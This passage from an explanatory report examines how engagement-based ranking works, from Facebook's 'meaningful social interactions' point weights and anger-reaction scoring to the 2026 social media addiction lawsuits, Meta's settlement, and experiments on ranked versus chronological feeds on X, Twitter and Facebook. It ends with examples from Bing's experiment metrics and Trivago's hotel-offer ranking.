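Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report from October 2021, Metz cites an internal note in which staff describe building the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

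Staff also used experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. They used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. A comment therefore earned points partly because it encouraged its recipient to post again, which was the behaviour Facebook wanted to revive. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, told Metz that the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

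The launch version gave these points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens" (roughly, words). Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. Metz reports that a reply to an event invitation earned 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 5 or 30, depending on the reply.

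Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people. It was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If it was 1 for friends, a significant comment from a stranger, even a five-word insult, would earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes from friends. A wedding photo with 50 likes and two significant comments, all from friends, would earn 50 + 60 = 110 points. A quarrel about parking with 15 significant comments from strangers would earn 15 × 30 × 0.3 = 135.

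So the formula only partly followed the survey. People had said the relationship mattered more than the type of interaction, but in this example the type can change the points by a factor of 30 and the relationship by only about three. A reshare with a sentence added also earned 30 points, although many people had placed little value on reshares.

### What happened to engagement and to users' opinions

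The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and, for the most part, raised the number of people using Facebook each day. In a November 2019 research note that Metz cites, staff also recorded gains in revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed. Hagey and Horwitz report that total time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Both can be true because the feed is only part of Facebook, but the higher revenue makes the change look less like a sacrifice.

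The gains varied by country and did not last. In India the change reduced the number of people using Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September 2018 the company had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that maximising MSI no longer increased visits.

Users were less pleased than the metrics suggested. In repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many felt that the quality of their feeds had fallen. According to one memo, people found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the extra weight on comments and reshares more than offset this benefit.

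### Publishers and political parties

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the list or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care did much worse. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

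Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found a similar pattern that November. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and the same was true of many of the 13 other popular publishers and sites in the analysis. This is a correlation, and an upsetting story may attract both clicks and angry comments without either causing the other. Even so, a publisher who wanted clicks had little reason to avoid provoking people.

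Political parties in Europe told Facebook much the same. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

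These explanations come from the parties themselves, and a party that has become nastier has a reason to blame an algorithm. Other evidence is hard to interpret. Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in 15 months, but those months followed violent clashes over Catalan independence. Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's digital strategist, thought the change was meant to suppress conservative videos, but he had seen political videos lose reach since mid-2017, months before the change launched.

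Still, the parties said they produced more of whatever the score rewarded, as models of competing creators predict. Facebook had tested three strengths of the new scale on some of its users before launch, but such small tests seldom show how creators will respond.

### Rewarding posts for what happens down the chain

Staff traced part of the problem to reshares, where they found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common. One term in the ranking formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

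Suppose a recipe would earn 4 points from a viewer's own reactions and 1 from other people's reactions further down the chain, while a rumour about a vaccine would earn 2 and 8. The recipe ranks first, by 4 to 2, if only the viewer's reactions count, but the rumour ranks first, by 10 to 5, if the downstream reactions count too. The system then shows the viewer the rumour, even though it interests them less, because it will provoke more reactions from other people.

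In early tests, reducing this term for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then proposed applying it more widely. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

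That condition made MSI a guardrail metric as well as the goal. If false posts earn points by provoking comments and reshares, a fix that stops them from spreading will usually lower MSI, and under the rule that loss counts against the fix. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political content. Lars Backstrom, its vice-president in charge of feed ranking, said the company had decided that, for sensitive topics, the drawbacks of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits.

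### The angry reaction

Facebook treated an angry reaction as evidence that people wanted more of a post. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a Washington Post report, trace how its weight changed:

| Date | Angry | Love and sad | Like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Facebook originally gave emoji reactions more weight than likes because choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like", so it should signal a stronger response. One employee asked early on whether the extra weight would favour controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait. Zuckerberg encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show that they disliked something, although this would bring them more of it. X's formula, by contrast, subtracts points for signs of displeasure.

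In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. In a 2020 document, staff counted 429 million angry reactions a week, against 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, against one for a like, angry reactions would have contributed only about 3% as many points as likes did. But they were concentrated on certain kinds of post, so they could still change how posts were ranked.

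Some employees opposed a lower weight for the angry reaction, arguing that anger is a basic human emotion and can help protest movements against corrupt governments. Reactions also mean different things in different places. In Myanmar, for example, people take "haha" on a serious post as an insult. In 2019, staff proposed separate weights for different reactions, but Facebook rejected a worldwide change at the last minute, a decision one employee later attributed to caution.

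Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. This undermined the original case for the points, which rested on the value of feedback to the person receiving it. Publicity also played a part. Metz found a July 2020 document in which staff asked the communications team whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

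After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and were just as active. The reports don't include the sizes of these effects. Facebook also changed other weights at about the same time and stopped counting single-character comments, which had each earned 15 points, so the change to the angry reaction may not account for the whole improvement. Activity may also have fallen slightly, since a test can miss a small drop.

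Even so, the result suggests that by 2020 the weight on anger was gaining Facebook little or nothing. The old weights were not Pareto-optimal for a company that wanted both high activity and less misinformation, because Facebook could have lowered them years earlier without sacrificing either.

### Why percentage penalties failed

Facebook also cut the ranking scores of posts that its systems classified as harmful, by between 50% and 90% according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the Post's reporting. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion.

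A cut moves a post below a rival only if

score × (1 − cut) < rival's score

Suppose a rival post scores 300. A 50% cut moves a post below the rival only if the post scored less than 600 before the cut, and a 90% cut does so only if it scored less than 3,000.

| Harmful post | Original score | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | 250 | 50 |
| Popular | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
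| Extreme | 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The extreme post's score would have to be halved 22 times to fall below 300. The penalties therefore worked on most harmful posts but failed on those with the highest scores, which were the most likely to appear at the top of people's feeds. A company that counted how many posts fell in the ranking could conclude that its penalties worked well, even though the few posts that stayed high reached the most people.

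Large multipliers made penalties even less effective. To encourage live broadcasts, Facebook gave live videos up to 600 times the weight of other posts. After a 90% cut, a live video with the maximum weight would still count 60 times as much as an ordinary post. Facebook capped the weight at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Capping the whole score, or ranking penalised posts below all others, would work however high the original score was.

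### Facebook's defence and the limits of the documents

Facebook disputed the interpretation of the documents more than the numbers in them. Nick Clegg (2021), then its vice-president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, and of attributing false motives to the company's leaders and staff. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change" because the feed had already counted likes, comments and shares. She also said that a significant amount of research had gone into MSI. Backstrom said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why Facebook employs a team to detect and limit the damage.

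Andy Stone, another spokesman, denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions" and pointed out that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades. Facebook's researchers had made a weaker claim. They had written that the formula rewarded negativity, which can be true even if the divisions are much older than Facebook.

The documents have serious limits. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin call them fragmented in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. Their outlet, Gizmodo, published three parts of a series of staff notes on MSI but left out two others because they contained sensitive information. A memo records what one employee or team thought, and colleagues sometimes disagreed in the comments. The newspapers also worked from the same set of documents, so their agreement confirms what staff wrote but not that the staff were right.

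The point values are the best-supported part of the record, and a Facebook spokesperson confirmed in 2021 that the weight of the angry reaction was still zero. The findings about misinformation are the next most reliable, because they came from the company's own data scientists, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The claim that MSI made politics nastier has the weakest support, since it rests largely on what political parties said about themselves.

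### Time spent as a goal

The MSI documents are mainly about comments and reshares, while recent lawsuits focus more on how long people stay. Zuckerberg has denied to Congress that increasing the time people spend on Facebook was ever the company's goal. Mosseri told CNN in 2018 that the company was "slightly overvaluing" time and undervaluing meaningful interactions, so it must have been giving time some value. Meta, Facebook's parent company, also warns investors that revenue may suffer if users become less engaged. Neither statement quite contradicts Zuckerberg, because a company can reward viewing time in a ranking formula without setting its staff a target for total hours.

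Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, gave a less favourable account in court in August 2026. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports his testimony that Meta focused on how often and for how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental well-being. He told the jury that if people step away from the product, "they are not going to make any money." The testimony was sworn, but it describes Meta's priorities in general terms rather than a specific target. Mosseri, now head of Instagram, had begun defending the company's record when a settlement ended the trial, so no jury decided between the two accounts.

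The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) mentions a pending lawsuit in which state lawyers similarly allege that TikTok designed its platform to addict young users. A jury has reached a verdict against YouTube over addictive design. A company could arrive at such a design by setting a target for viewing time, or by running a long series of A/B tests in which the more absorbing version won, so neither the allegation nor the verdict establishes that a target existed.

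### The trials of 2026

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. The verdict came a day after another in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The judge let the $6 million verdict stand in June (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July.

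The case was a bellwether, a test case that helps courts and lawyers gauge how similar lawsuits might end. The verdict establishes the companies' liability to one person, subject to appeal. It doesn't estimate how the services affect the average teenager or separate the effect of ranking from that of notifications, autoplay or endless scrolling.

Companies have since avoided further verdicts in several test cases. In May, Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok settled the first federal case brought by a school district, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group critical of the industry. *TikTok settles second addiction case* (Stan, 2026) reports that YouTube and then TikTok settled with a Florida teenager whose case was due for trial in Los Angeles in July. The teenager dropped her claim against Meta days before the trial, without a public explanation, according to *Meta Dodges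 Second Teen Harm Trial as Plaintiff Drops Case* (Mitchell, 2026).

A second Los Angeles trial reached jury selection in the autumn. Meta settled on 30 October, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled the following Monday. The next federal school-district case, from Tucson, Arizona, is due in January 2027. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and make more of its documents public, so these settlements are weak evidence of whether the allegations are true.

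### Meta's agreement with the states

The largest case began in 2023, when 29 states sued Meta. They alleged that it had designed features that drove compulsive use by children, had misled the public about the risks and had illegally collected data on children under 13. American law gives platforms some protection from liability for what their users post, so such lawsuits focus on design. In Massachusetts's separate case, the state's highest court ruled in April 2026 that this protection doesn't automatically cover claims about how a company designs its product.

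The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports a payment of up to $17.1 billion and a separate deal of more than $1 billion for Texas. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge has approved the agreement with the 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

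The legal news service MLex (2026) calculates that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years. The other $5 billion or so depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying the same amount between them. Meta's average annual payment comes to between 0.6% and 0.9% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

The limits on use in Meta's settlement matter more for engagement targets than the money does. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes two limits for users under 18, which only a parent can lift and which would tighten if rivals agreed to similar terms.

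| | Initial limit | If rivals agree |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | 2 hours across Instagram and Facebook | 1 hour |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

The Georgia Consumer Protection Division (2026) describes the stricter daily limit as 60 minutes on each platform. On that reading, a teenager who spends two hours a day on Instagram alone would lose an hour, while one who splits the two hours equally between Instagram and Facebook would lose nothing. The limits last for five years.

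Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use and again when their daily total reaches 60 and 90 minutes. It must silence notifications at night and during school hours, and hide the number of likes on teenagers' own posts. Teenagers will see prompts to turn off autoplay and personalised feeds. An independent auditor will check compliance.

The two-hour limit applies to each teenager, not to average use, so Meta can't offset heavy users with light ones. A more absorbing feed still gains Meta extra time, but only until the teenager reaches the limit for that day. The terms the states announced don't change the weights in the ranking score. Meta could also try to earn more from each minute, for example by showing more advertisements.

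A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so Meta would lose viewing time to its competitors and the teenager might not go to sleep any earlier. The stricter terms therefore apply only if those competitors accept similar ones, which reduces how much viewing time Meta would lose by acting first.

*Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some critics doubted that a law or court order imposing the same restrictions as the Meta settlement would survive a constitutional challenge. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the settlement imperfect but said it contained many of the protections her organisation had sought.

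## Experiments on engagement ranking and what users want

Facebook's records show what its staff measured and believed. Outside researchers can check such claims by recording what a ranked feed shows people and asking what they think of it, or by changing the feed and tracking what happens to users.

### Posts that clash with users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared what 715 American users of X said they valued with the posts X promoted to them. In September and October 2024, a browser extension recorded each person's "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains only posts from accounts they follow. Participants also stated how much they cared about the 19 basic values in a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring and tradition. A language model labelled the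 values each post expressed.

For posts from followed accounts, the researchers estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of promotion to "For You". They compared the result with the person's own priorities using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one reverses the other. Suppose someone ranks four values in the order caring, creativity, tradition, power. If the feed promotes creativity most, followed by tradition, power and caring, the correlation is −0.2, although creativity, tradition and power keep their order.

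People followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, X tended to promote the ones that matched less well, with an average correlation of −0.15. The table shows these results by party, along with the values in the posts that people liked, reposted or answered.

| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
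|---|---|---|
| Values that X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

X promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. Anyone who values caring and dependability more would get a poor match, so the party gap may partly reflect which values Democrats and Republicans hold. In a second study with the same design, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch is well supported for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

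Epstein and colleagues suspect that when people reply to infuriating posts, Twitter's ranking shows them more of these posts. People often reply to argue, and Twitter's 2023 formula gave a reply as much weight as 27 likes.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, but only about 65 (6.8%) were replies, too few to say much about how Democrats and Republicans differ. The study was also observational, so the researchers did not test whether changing the reply weight would reduce the mismatch. In its summary, Stanford HAI goes beyond the data by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of the recorded engagement, matched people's values fairly well.

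Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who had access to its internal data, has since supported the explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke people into responding. Bier said that X gave the predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts in July 2026 and that this cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level, but he gave no data for the drop. In the August code, the reply weight for mutual followers is 15 higher than the usual weight, which makes it four times as large, not 15 times.

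Even a reliable mismatch wouldn't prove that users dislike the posts. A person who values tolerance may want to read about an intolerant proposal before the town council votes on it. Researchers have to ask users about the posts themselves to learn whether they dislike them.

### Anger and satisfaction on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports such a test with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. An extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. For each tweet, in random order, participants judged the author's emotions, described their own and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

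The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than 68% of those in the chronological feed. A difference of 0.06 would put the average ranked tweet above 52% of chronological tweets, close to the 50% that would mean no difference.

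Political tweets in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). The ranked feed made readers sadder and more anxious, but also happier, each by about 0.1.

People liked the ranked feed slightly better than the chronological feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would conclude that engagement ranking served its users slightly better, and would miss the worse result on politics unless it separated the answers by topic.

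The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. They answered just after reading each tweet, so the results don't show whether their anger lasted. Participants may have misjudged the emotions of the people who wrote the tweets, but this is less of a concern because labels from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, gave broadly similar results.

### The cost of giving people what they ask for

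The researchers also built a third feed, made up of the ten tweets out of about twenty that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed and made readers happier.

Much of this improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. The new feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own party, but about as much towards the opponents as before. Such a feed would satisfy a reader who wanted to see insults aimed only at the other party. Readers' opinions of the two sides after using the new feed did not differ significantly from their opinions after using the engagement-ranked one.

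Participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, sharply reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

In the test, ranking by stated preference had a limited choice of tweets, because engagement ranking had already selected about half of them. People might welcome polite posts from political opponents if a feed could find them. An earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own racial or religious group. People may favour their own political side more deliberately than their own race or religion, in which case asking them to reflect won't remove the political favouritism.

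### Other ways to measure what people want

What users appear to want also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and counted their interactions to measure revealed preferences, meaning what people's behaviour suggests they want. To measure stated preferences, they then showed the participants eight new posts of the same types and asked them to divide ten coins among the posts according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed.

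Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but did not interact with the reliable sources more often. One participant recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown many more.

These results can't show how common the gap is. Kim and colleagues wanted to interview people about it, so they dropped the four who showed no gap and based their analysis on 20 who did. The threshold was also easy to meet. Participants counted as having a gap if they interacted with low-quality news after allocating one coin or less to that type of post, and ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each. Someone who wanted a bit of everything could qualify by liking one such post.

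In interviews, the same 20 people arranged posts for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds put trustworthy sources first and resembled a feed sorted by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. They also included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement feed, which seems to contradict the Twitter result. But the participants were choosing for somebody else, and people may choose a balanced mix of views for a stranger while wanting fewer posts from political opponents in their own feed.

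Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers, so they may express good intentions that they wouldn't follow. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, avoided this problem by letting people restrict themselves. In an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, they gave some participants an app that could set daily limits on their future use of social media and similar apps. Nobody paid these participants to set limits, yet their use fell by about 16% over 12 weeks. People with no trouble controlling their use would gain nothing from such a limit.

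Another group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps less during those weeks and after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which is time people would rather spend otherwise.

In the earlier model of users who scroll for longer than they want, a visit contains five wanted items, so a share of 31% would mean about two unwanted ones. The other 69% is just as important for a company interpreting engagement, because it means that most viewing time is something people are content to do. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The experiment also didn't vary how the apps ranked posts, so it can't show how much of the 31% comes from ranking rather than from notifications, friends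 or boredom.

People can also be satisfied with a feed that misleads them. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a 2026 experiment in which engagement ranking left participants with less accurate and more polarised beliefs than any other method tested, yet they rated that feed as more "insightful". A platform that chose its feed by asking users how insightful it was, instead of counting clicks, would still have chosen the one that left them with the least accurate beliefs.

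### Turning ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

Asking people about single posts can't show how months of ranking affect them. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied this during the 2020 American election by randomly assigning consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either a chronological feed or the usual ranking for three months.

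The people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and liked, commented and shared less. They turned some of their attention to other recommenders. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that they spent 2.2 extra hours on TikTok and 5.6 on YouTube over the whole period.

On Facebook, the chronological feed nearly halved the share of uncivil posts but raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* attributes the rise to the chronological feed not demoting sources that repeatedly share misinformation, as Meta otherwise does. Both kinds of post were rare to begin with, at about 3% of what people saw.

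None of this measurably changed people's political knowledge or attitudes, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Two related experiments, one removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds and the other showing people a third less from like-minded sources, didn't change affective polarisation either. Removing reshares did slightly lower people's knowledge of the news, by 0.07 standard deviations, so reshares evidently spread news as well as the misinformation that Facebook's staff had found.

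Cunningham (2023) argues that many readers took "no significant effect" to mean "no effect". The three experiments could detect changes in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations or more, after an average of six weeks. American polarisation grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or about 0.03 a year. If the two scales are comparable, six weeks with a different feed could have undone most of a year's growth without the researchers noticing.

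The experiments also changed only the participants' own feeds, while their friends, newspapers and politicians carried on as before. Allowing for this and for the short exposure, Cunningham roughly guesses that social media's total effect on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. An effect just below the detection limit could then mean a total effect of between 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations.

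Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the growth in polarisation. Polarisation began rising about 20 years before social media existed, and from 1996 to 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Many other countries with the same platforms saw no similar rise. This evidence concerns social media as a whole, so it is limited as evidence about Facebook and even more limited as evidence about ranking.

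Meta's involvement is another reason for caution. Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to observe the collaboration, called the research rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence. The company had agreed that it couldn't block the findings.

### Turning ranking on at X

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment on X without the platform's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They paid American users to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Roughly a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure what happens when people start using a ranked feed as well as when they stop.

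The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Only the first two figures in the middle column are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

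Among people who had used the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched also became more likely to consider inflation, immigration and crime priorities, and less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

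Switching ranking off didn't reverse these views. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain this, because the group used to test it was three times as large as the other. Gauthier and colleagues propose that people had begun to follow accounts the ranked feed showed them, so months or years of ranking had partly shaped their chronological feeds. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those newly on the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The chronological feeds of those newly on the ranked feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts.

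This may be one reason Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes. Their participants had already used ranked feeds and kept the friends and pages they had found there. The Twitter audit has the same weakness, because its chronological feed showed posts from accounts that people may have discovered through ranking. If so, comparing the two feeds would understate ranking's effect.

Another explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently. In the study, they were somewhat older and more educated, and they used X more for news. Adjusting for such traits didn't remove the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

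The rightward shift may also be specific to X. Its ranking raised conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% of the feed and cut posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. Gauthier and colleagues caution that such effects depend on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences. An earlier study they cite found that ranking favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership can't be the whole explanation.

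### From a different feed to a worse life

These comparisons switch the whole ranking system on or off. Moving from X's ranked feed to its chronological one removes the predictions, the weights and all posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Moving from Facebook's ranked feed also removes its penalties for misinformation. A ranking formula with a lower reply weight might avoid much of the anger found in the Twitter audit while keeping the entertainment that people liked, but a comparison with a chronological feed can't test that. Companies can test it with their own A/B tests, but they seldom publish the results.

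Longer tests would reveal slow changes in habits, such as the retention gain from Kuaishou's learned policy, which took about 80 days to show clearly. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months and publish the combined results. Even a test that long wouldn't reveal how a formula changes what people post, since both groups see the changed posts.

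Researchers also have to show that amplification harms users, since either can occur without the other. Suppose a ranked feed doubles the share of angry posts from 5% to 10%. An audit would find strong amplification. The reader may be angry but glad to know if the extra posts are about a dangerous crossing outside their children's school, whereas they have probably wasted an evening if the posts are strangers' quarrels about a film. An audit for anger would also miss the harm done by a feed of cheerful recipes that keeps someone up until two in the morning.

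Of these feed experiments, only the X experiment has a reported result for general wellbeing, and it found no significant effect. This is some evidence against a large harm to the average active user within seven weeks. It doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people, whose answers would barely change the average. All the participants were also adults, whereas the lawsuits against Meta concern children.

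## Rankings that raised revenue at users' expense

A search engine's revenue can rise when its results get worse, even though search is easier to judge than a feed because people come to it with something to find. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave some Bing users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

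### What the Bing bug did to the metrics

People who didn't find what they wanted searched again and clicked more on advertisements, which had become more relevant compared with the ordinary results. If queries rose by exactly 10% and revenue by exactly 30%, revenue per query rose by about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18), so extra searching explains only part of the gain.

Two of the main goals that executives had set for Bing were its share of all searches and its revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues observe that if short-term gains on such measures were a reliable guide, "we would intentionally degrade quality to raise query share and revenue". To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three parts:

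queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't show which version is better in an A/B test, because the company decides how many people go into each group. Queries per session are hard to interpret, because they can fall when people find the answer sooner or when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend trying to raise sessions per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

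Suppose the average user makes 10 visits a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in total. Worse results then raise queries per visit to 2.35 and cut visits to 9.5. Total queries rise 12% to 22.3, although people are coming back less often. A team that watched only total queries wouldn't see them drop below their old level until visits had fallen by 15%.

Sessions per user can mislead too. Someone who gives up on a search before lunch and tries again afterwards adds two sessions to the count. Kohavi and colleagues would rather count the tasks people use Bing for, but tasks are hard to identify.

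### Trivago's top offers

Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices, designed its ranking to take account of what it earned. For each hotel, it collected offers from booking sites and displayed one of them in large green type. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020), the system chose that offer by calculating a composite score for each one from the price of the room, the amount the booking site would pay Trivago for a click, and several other inputs. The offer with the highest score took the top position. The system also removed offers whose payment per click was below a minimum, however cheap the room was.

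Suppose one site offers a room for $200 and pays Trivago $1 per click, while another offers it for $206 and pays $3. The dearer offer wins if the score treats an extra $1 per click as worth more than $3 off the price. Trivago's real weights are confidential, but two computer scientists examined them for the court, using data from three dates and four cities. They agreed on these figures:

- A dearer offer took the top position over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings.
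- The top offer was within 5% of the cheapest in 79.3% of listings and more than 10% above it in about 11%.
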